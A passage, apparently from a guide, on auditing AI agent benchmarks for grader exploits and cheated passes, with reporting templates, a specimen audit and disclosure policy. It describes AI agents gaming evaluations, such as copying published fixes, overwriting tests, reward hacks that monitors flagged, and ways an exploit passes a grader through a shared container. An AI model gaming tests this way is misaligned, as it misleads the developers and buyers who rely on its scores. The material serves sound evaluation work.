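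Looking for faulty tasks in failed runs can also favour the models that produced those runs. In one stage of their work on SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues had an AI judge examine failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The judge flagged 54 tasks whose tests had rejected a reasonable solution, including 39 that a separate check of the task files had missed. Claude Opus 5 then came first on the revised benchmark, with 99.4%.

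This does not prove bias. Engineers reviewed every flag, a second engineer solved each task that had revised instructions by working from the text alone, and a final review covered the whole benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol also came only sixth. But this stage could not have found a task that unfairly failed only a Gemini or Kimi model.

Some auditors hide model results from the judges who decide whether a task is fair. Zhang and colleagues did not show their AI judges how often models had solved a task, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the task's description and tests. If model failures prompt the search for unfair tasks, as they often will, the auditor should apply the same criterion to every task and then publish each model's score with and without the removed tasks.

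These choices can change a leaderboard. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on tasks they had flagged, then regraded 2,186 fixes that had originally failed, and 61% passed. If all the fixes that passed counted as correct, 28 of the top 30 entries would change rank. They treat the gains as an upper limit because looser tests also let some wrong fixes through. When they loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed.

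### A record for each task

The simplest way to organize this information is to keep one record per task, plus one for each run that needs a label. The examples below are invented.

| Field | A disputed run | A task that resisted an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Task 17, model A, run 1 | Task 52 |
| Version | Benchmark 2.1, original grader | Benchmark 2.1, original grader |
| Status | Undecided pass | Not hacked; isolation failure present |
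| Evidence | Transcript, steps 140 to 152 | Attack logs; the grader code that shares the container |
| Attempts | Two reviewers and one AI judge, with their separate labels | Ten attacks by one named model, without the grader's code |
| Reason undecided | The agent opened a page containing the solution, but its own fix is different | Every attack reached the time limit before grading began |
| Effect on the score | Adds one point to the solve rate if clean | Adds one point to the hack rate if a later attack succeeds |

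The status field has to cover up to three separate questions: whether an exploit can pass the task, whether the model earned its pass, and whether the task is fair. A task can be both hackable and unfair, so a single list of mutually exclusive statuses would lose information. Each question should allow "not tested" as an answer. Settled tasks need records too, so that the status counts for each question add up to the total number of tasks in the benchmark and any missing task is easy to spot.

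Evidence should be specific enough for someone else to check. Dan and colleagues' engineers recorded whether each claimed defect held up fully, partly or not at all, and cited the file and line. They rejected the claims against 45 tasks and left those tasks unchanged. Keeping the rejected claims on record spares the next auditor from investigating them again. Zhang and colleagues released every verdict with the evidence from running the tests.

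A task's status can change when a stronger model finds a new exploit or a maintainer repairs the grader. The auditor should then add a dated entry and keep the old one, so readers can tell which status applied when a published score was calculated.

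## What should the finished write-up contain?

An auditor who has labelled the runs, graded the flaws and recorded the undecided tasks still has to explain the result to people who did none of that work. Several groups published reporting guidance in 2025 and 2026, mostly for people who build benchmarks, run them or publish leaderboards. An auditor explaining both a hacked score and a real model's score has to combine this guidance and fill some gaps.

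### What existing guidance covers

*BenchJack* includes a template for auditors who attack a benchmark. The auditor delivers the working exploit, a log of a successful run and a written report. The report opens with a one-paragraph summary that gives the number of flaws at each severity level and a one-word hackability rating. It then explains the benchmark, the exploit and the findings for each class of flaw, with file and line numbers as evidence. The auditor also lists any flaws that can't be exploited, explains why, and ends with fixes in order of priority. The template's main weakness is that the hacked score and the baseline appear only in the description of the exploit, so a reader who stops after the summary sees neither.

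Zhu and colleagues wrote their checklist for developers describing their own benchmarks. Its 13 reporting items, listed in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, include the steps taken against flaws, the likely effect of any remaining flaws (in words and in numbers), confidence intervals, advice on interpreting flawed results, and scores for humans and for a trivial agent. When Zhu and colleagues checked ten benchmarks, none met every reporting item, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance software work, shows why developers should measure a flaw's effect. It got credit for discussing grader hacking and describing a defence, but its developers had not measured the effect, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100%.

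Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, prevent it by closing loopholes and putting clear rules in the prompt, and agree on what agents may do on each benchmark. These practices mainly help evaluators get cleaner scores, not report inflated ones. But an agreed list of permissions would also give auditors a rule for what counts as legitimate, and auditors who used the same list could compare their results.

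In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that publishers adopt the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the developers did to limit leaks and how much uncertainty remains. Publishers would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test without disclosing what the test contained or how it was vetted.

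Readers need both the original score and the score with faulty tasks removed, because the two can differ considerably. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Across 13 models, the average chance of succeeding on a task five times out of five was 20.8% on the original benchmark and 40.0% on the other 25 tasks. The lower figure counts failures on faulty tasks against the agents. The higher one may overstate their ability, because the researchers developed their criteria for faulty tasks partly by looking at tasks that almost every agent had failed.

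The most detailed advice on record-keeping is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, a network of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings. They should also keep full logs for the tested model and any AI judge, label each run as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, and check automated transcript scanners against human labels. The document leaves the special problems of testing agents to other guidance, and it does not cover how to interpret results, including how to explain an inflated score.

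More general standards are also appearing. *EvalCards* (2025) reviews the literature on poor evaluation reporting and how it affects readers, and proposes a standard format. NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices. According to the draft, consistent practice in this area is only beginning to emerge.

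These sources all favour evidence that someone else can check, but they differ on what to do about a known flaw. Hamin and Edelman would fix it, Zhu and colleagues would also estimate its effect, and Ganhotra would publish a second score. An audit may need all three, because fixing a test doesn't correct the scores already published.

BenchJack's template, the checklist's reporting items, CAISI's three practices and Ganhotra's audit trail all lack a rule for scoring runs that cheated. None of them requires a new attack on a benchmark after it is patched, although BenchJack's results show how often patched benchmarks can be hacked again.

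### The contents in order

The order below lets readers understand each part from the parts before it. The last column gives the closest existing guidance.

| Part | Why it belongs | Closest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, version and auditor | A result applies only to the grader, model and settings that produced it | NAAIMES |
| Rule of legitimacy | Readers who would allow web searches need to know if the auditor did not | Hamin and Edelman |
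| Inflated score | Readers must know whether an exploit or a real model got it | *BenchJack* |
| Baseline and how the auditor obtained it | Earned and attainable scores can be far apart | *BenchJack*; Zhu and colleagues |
| Counting rule | The same labels can produce several different scores | None of the four above |
| Reliability of the labels | Every labelling error carries over into the solve rate | NAAIMES; Kirgis and colleagues |
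| Graded flaws | Maintainers need to know what to repair first | *BenchJack* |
| Unresolved tasks | Readers will otherwise assume that these tasks are sound | *BenchJack*; Ganhotra |
| Fixes and retests | A repair may fail, or may block honest work | Zhu and colleagues, for fixes only |
| Limits on the conclusion | Readers may apply the result to models or versions that nobody tested | Zhu and colleagues |

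NAAIMES describes preregistration, a strict way of fixing the rules in advance. Evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they connect the model. They can also partly set the limits in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, includes an item about which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. A buyer's auditor could likewise state beforehand what solve rate would be too low.

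METR's 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits much of this into a few paragraphs. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks. Staff reviewed them and confirmed 14. The monitor had caught 95% of known hacks by other models, so if it did as well here, it missed about one. Counting the 14 runs as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

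METR also recalculated the horizon without seven faulty tasks, which raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. It warned that this procedure was "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. Removing the seven tasks and counting the reward hacks as successes gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered even that far from concerning, so readers could see that its conclusion didn't depend on either choice.

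### A one-page specimen

The example below uses the invented audit of 100 tasks, in which model A passed 60. It adds an exploit that passes 90 tasks. The exploit fails on the other ten, and the reason is known for seven of them but not for the remaining three.

The sample write-up needs one more invented result, an estimate of model A's attainable score. The auditor reran model A without web access, and it had 51 clean passes. This is the figure to compare with the exploit's 90.

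| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope, version and auditor | Benchmark 2.1, all 100 tasks, original grader. Model A, one attempt per task, with web access. The auditor has no stake in model A or the benchmark, and nobody else had to approve this text. |
| Rule of legitimacy | A pass is cheated if the agent used a published solution to the task or interfered with the grader. General web searches are allowed. We set this rule before the run. |
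| Inflated scores | The exploit passed 90 tasks and solved none. In a separate run, model A passed 60. It did not use the exploit. |
| Baselines | An agent that does nothing passed 0 tasks. Model A earned 38 to 44 of its 60 passes. Without web access, it had 51 clean passes in one run. |
| Counting rule | Cheated passes count as failures, which gives 38% to 44%. Dropping them gives 49% to 52%, and counting them as successes gives 60%. |
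| Reliability of the labels | Two people read all 60 passes separately. They agreed on 51 at first and on 54 after discussion. The other 6 remain undecided. They also read the 51 passes from the rerun and found no cheating. |
| Graded flaws | High: the agent and the grader share a container on 93 tasks. We built the exploit with the grader's code and know of no model that has used it. Medium: solutions are available online. Model A used them in 16 to 22 passes. The appendix gives the criteria. |
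| Unresolved tasks | Seven tasks resisted the exploit because their tests run in a separate container. Tasks 12, 31 and 77 resisted it for no known reason. Four of the tasks that model A failed are broken. We did not check the tasks it passed for faults. |
| Fixes and retests | Version 2.2 runs all tests in a separate container. The exploit now passes 0 tasks, and all 100 reference solutions still pass. Nobody has tried a new attack. |
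| Limits | The 90% is a minimum for version 2.1. It does not show that any published score is inflated. The results for model A do not apply to other models. |

The entry on unresolved tasks should distinguish the three that share a container with the agent from the seven that are graded separately, so that readers don't assume all ten are secure. The 90 hacked tasks also share a container with the agent, so a better version of the exploit might pass 93. The seven separately graded tasks are safer from this exploit, though they may have other flaws.

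A reader can also work out how much the exploit could help model A. If it worked every time, model A would pass the 90 exposed tasks and anywhere from none to all of the other ten, for a score of 90% to 100%. The possible gain, which no one has observed, is therefore 39 to 49 points over the 51% it scored without web access.

### Two headlines for the same data

A misleading headline for this audit would be: "Model A's 90% score was fake: it can really solve only 38%."

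An editor could miss the error in the headline because both of its numbers appear in the specimen. The 90% is the exploit's score, while model A scored 60%. The 38% is the low end of a range for what model A earned legitimately in one run, and it solved 51% when it had to work without the web. The headline implies that cheating added 52 points to model A's score, but the evidence supports at most 22.

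An accurate headline would be: "Exploit passes 90 of 100 tasks without solving any; in a separate test, model A earned 38 to 44 of its 60 passes." It's long, but it makes clear which score belongs to the exploit and which to the model. If only one finding fits, a story about the benchmark should use the exploit's 90 passes, and a story about the model should use its 38 to 44 earned passes.

A headline can also mislead in the developer's favour. "Audit finds model A scored 60% without using the exploit" is true, but it leaves out at least 16 cheated passes.

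### Should the auditor publish the working exploit?

Publishing the exploit lets other people run it and check the score. Otherwise, they have to trust the auditor's 90% much as they had to trust the leaderboard. Publication also puts pressure on maintainers who might ignore a private warning. Withholding one exploit may protect the benchmark less than expected, because Wang and colleagues have released BenchJack, which anyone can use to attack the same benchmark.

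However, a published exploit can help people and later models cheat, and results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that even a description without code helps some models. If the flaw also endangers the host computer, as AgentBench's does, publishing an exploit could harm people uninvolved in the audit.

Software security researchers often tell maintainers about a flaw privately and set a date for publishing the details. The same approach suits benchmarks, provided the auditor publishes the main finding immediately. Buyers who rely on the scores need to know the hacked score, the affected version, the number of exposed tasks and the general kind of flaw, but they don't need the script that exploits it. The date matters because some flaws can't be patched, so an auditor who promised to wait for a fix might never publish the details.

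While the exploit script is withheld, an independent reviewer can run it and confirm the score. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. When the script is released, readers can use the hash to check that it is the same one the auditor had when the hash was published. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes items on cryptographic commitments of this sort and on the policy for withholding sensitive details. The write-up should include that policy even if it omits the exploit.

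A finding is of little use if people can't look it up later. Kirgis and colleagues point out that reports of benchmark problems are scattered across blog posts, papers and social media. They call for a public registry organised by benchmark. An auditor could register the summary immediately and add the exploit on the agreed date.

### Should the auditor release transcripts that reveal the tasks?

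Transcripts are the best evidence for a label of "cheated" or "clean". IQuest-Coder-V1's developer released its transcripts, which let outsiders discover that the model had copied fixes. But a transcript usually contains the task and may contain the answer, so a later model trained on it could pass from memory. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object to releasing transcripts over contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

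This is a reasonable compromise for a private benchmark. The case for secrecy is weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks and fixes are already public, though releasing more solutions could still add to the contamination. An auditor can also mark released files with a canary, a unique string that lets developers find the files and leave them out of training data, but this works only if developers look for it.

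An auditor who can't release transcripts should usually still release the label for each task, because labels reveal much less. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for not saying which of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks it found broken. Readers therefore can't use the audit to calculate the second score that Ganhotra recommends, though a list of task numbers and verdicts would be enough.

The auditor can usually release the records of disputed runs too, since they give step numbers and reasons without reproducing the transcript.

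### Does someone have to read every run?

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection. In their main example, an evaluation of one model on Cybench has 400 attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, for a total of up to a billion tokens.

AI judges make reading transcripts cheaper, but they still cost money, especially if the auditor keeps revising the rubric and rerunning it. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed budget might be better spent on more runs or tasks. They reply that a judge reads each transcript only a few times, while an agent has to process its growing history at every step. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely reveals more than additional runs would.

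More runs reduce the random error in a score, but if the model cheats as often in the new runs as in the old ones, the average stays just as inflated. Extra runs make more sense once the auditor has a good idea of how often the model cheats and wants a more precise solve rate.

In METR's evaluation, a monitor cut the share of runs that staff reviewed for reward hacking to 7%. An auditor can rely on a similar reduction only if the monitor is accurate on the benchmark being audited.

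Sampling is another way to save labour, and Dubois and colleagues describe two kinds. Random sampling shows roughly how common cheating is, while targeted sampling turns up examples faster, for instance by concentrating on passes that took suspiciously few steps or on models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The write-up shouldn't combine the two sets of results, because cheating in half of the 20 shortest passes wouldn't mean there was cheating in half of all passes.

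In the specimen, reading all 60 passes was feasible. With 6,000 passes, an auditor with little time might read 200 at random to estimate the rate of cheating and another 50 suspicious ones to learn how the model cheats. The report would then give 200 and 50 as separate sample sizes.

### Who pays the auditor, and who approves the text?

A company that sells security services has a financial interest in finding serious flaws. It also has the skills to find them, and excluding such companies would leave fewer people able to do the work. The conflict of interest matters less when readers can check a claim themselves. Anyone with the script can rerun an exploit and count the tasks it passes. Rating a flaw "critical" involves more judgment, so an auditor who sells repairs should take particular care to publish the criteria.

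Interests like this are common. Cursor, which audited Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro, has its own coding model, and Ganhotra notes that Cursor announced it with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Doubts about SWE-bench Pro could make CursorBench more attractive. Several researchers who wrote with Kirgis work at Transluce, Meridian Labs or Apollo Research, which make tools for analysing transcripts, and the paper calls for investment in such tools. Neither interest refutes the findings. Readers can check both Cursor's rerun and the faults in τ-bench, and a sentence disclosing the interest lets them decide how much to check.

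Developer approval is harder to assess, because readers can't see what the developer might have blocked. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR explains in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review to be a check for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

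The arrangement has benefits, since it gave METR access to early versions of the model, to its reasoning and to confidential information about its development. METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal such information. An auditor who refused all review might get none of this access and so know less about why the model behaved as it did.

If a developer can block unfavourable reports, the absence of a report is hard to interpret, and the published ones may look better than the full set even if every sentence in them is true. *Evaluation Cards* has an item on this "file-drawer" risk, which covers what limited publication and how the evaluators dealt with selective or missing results. It also includes a timeline of when the runs took place and who saw the results. METR's report has a useful timeline, which shows that OpenAI warned on November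 12 of a possible bug in the model and that METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

The write-up should name anyone who could change or block the text, state what they were allowed to change, and list the changes they requested if the agreement permits it. It should also separate findings that needed the developer's help from those that did not. METR was free to publish any part of its evaluation that relied only on access that had since become public. In the specimen, the exploit needs no permission from model A's developer because it attacks a benchmark and doesn't use the model. If the auditor had used model A's private reasoning to label the cheated passes, the developer might have had a say over the 38% to 44% but not over the 90%.
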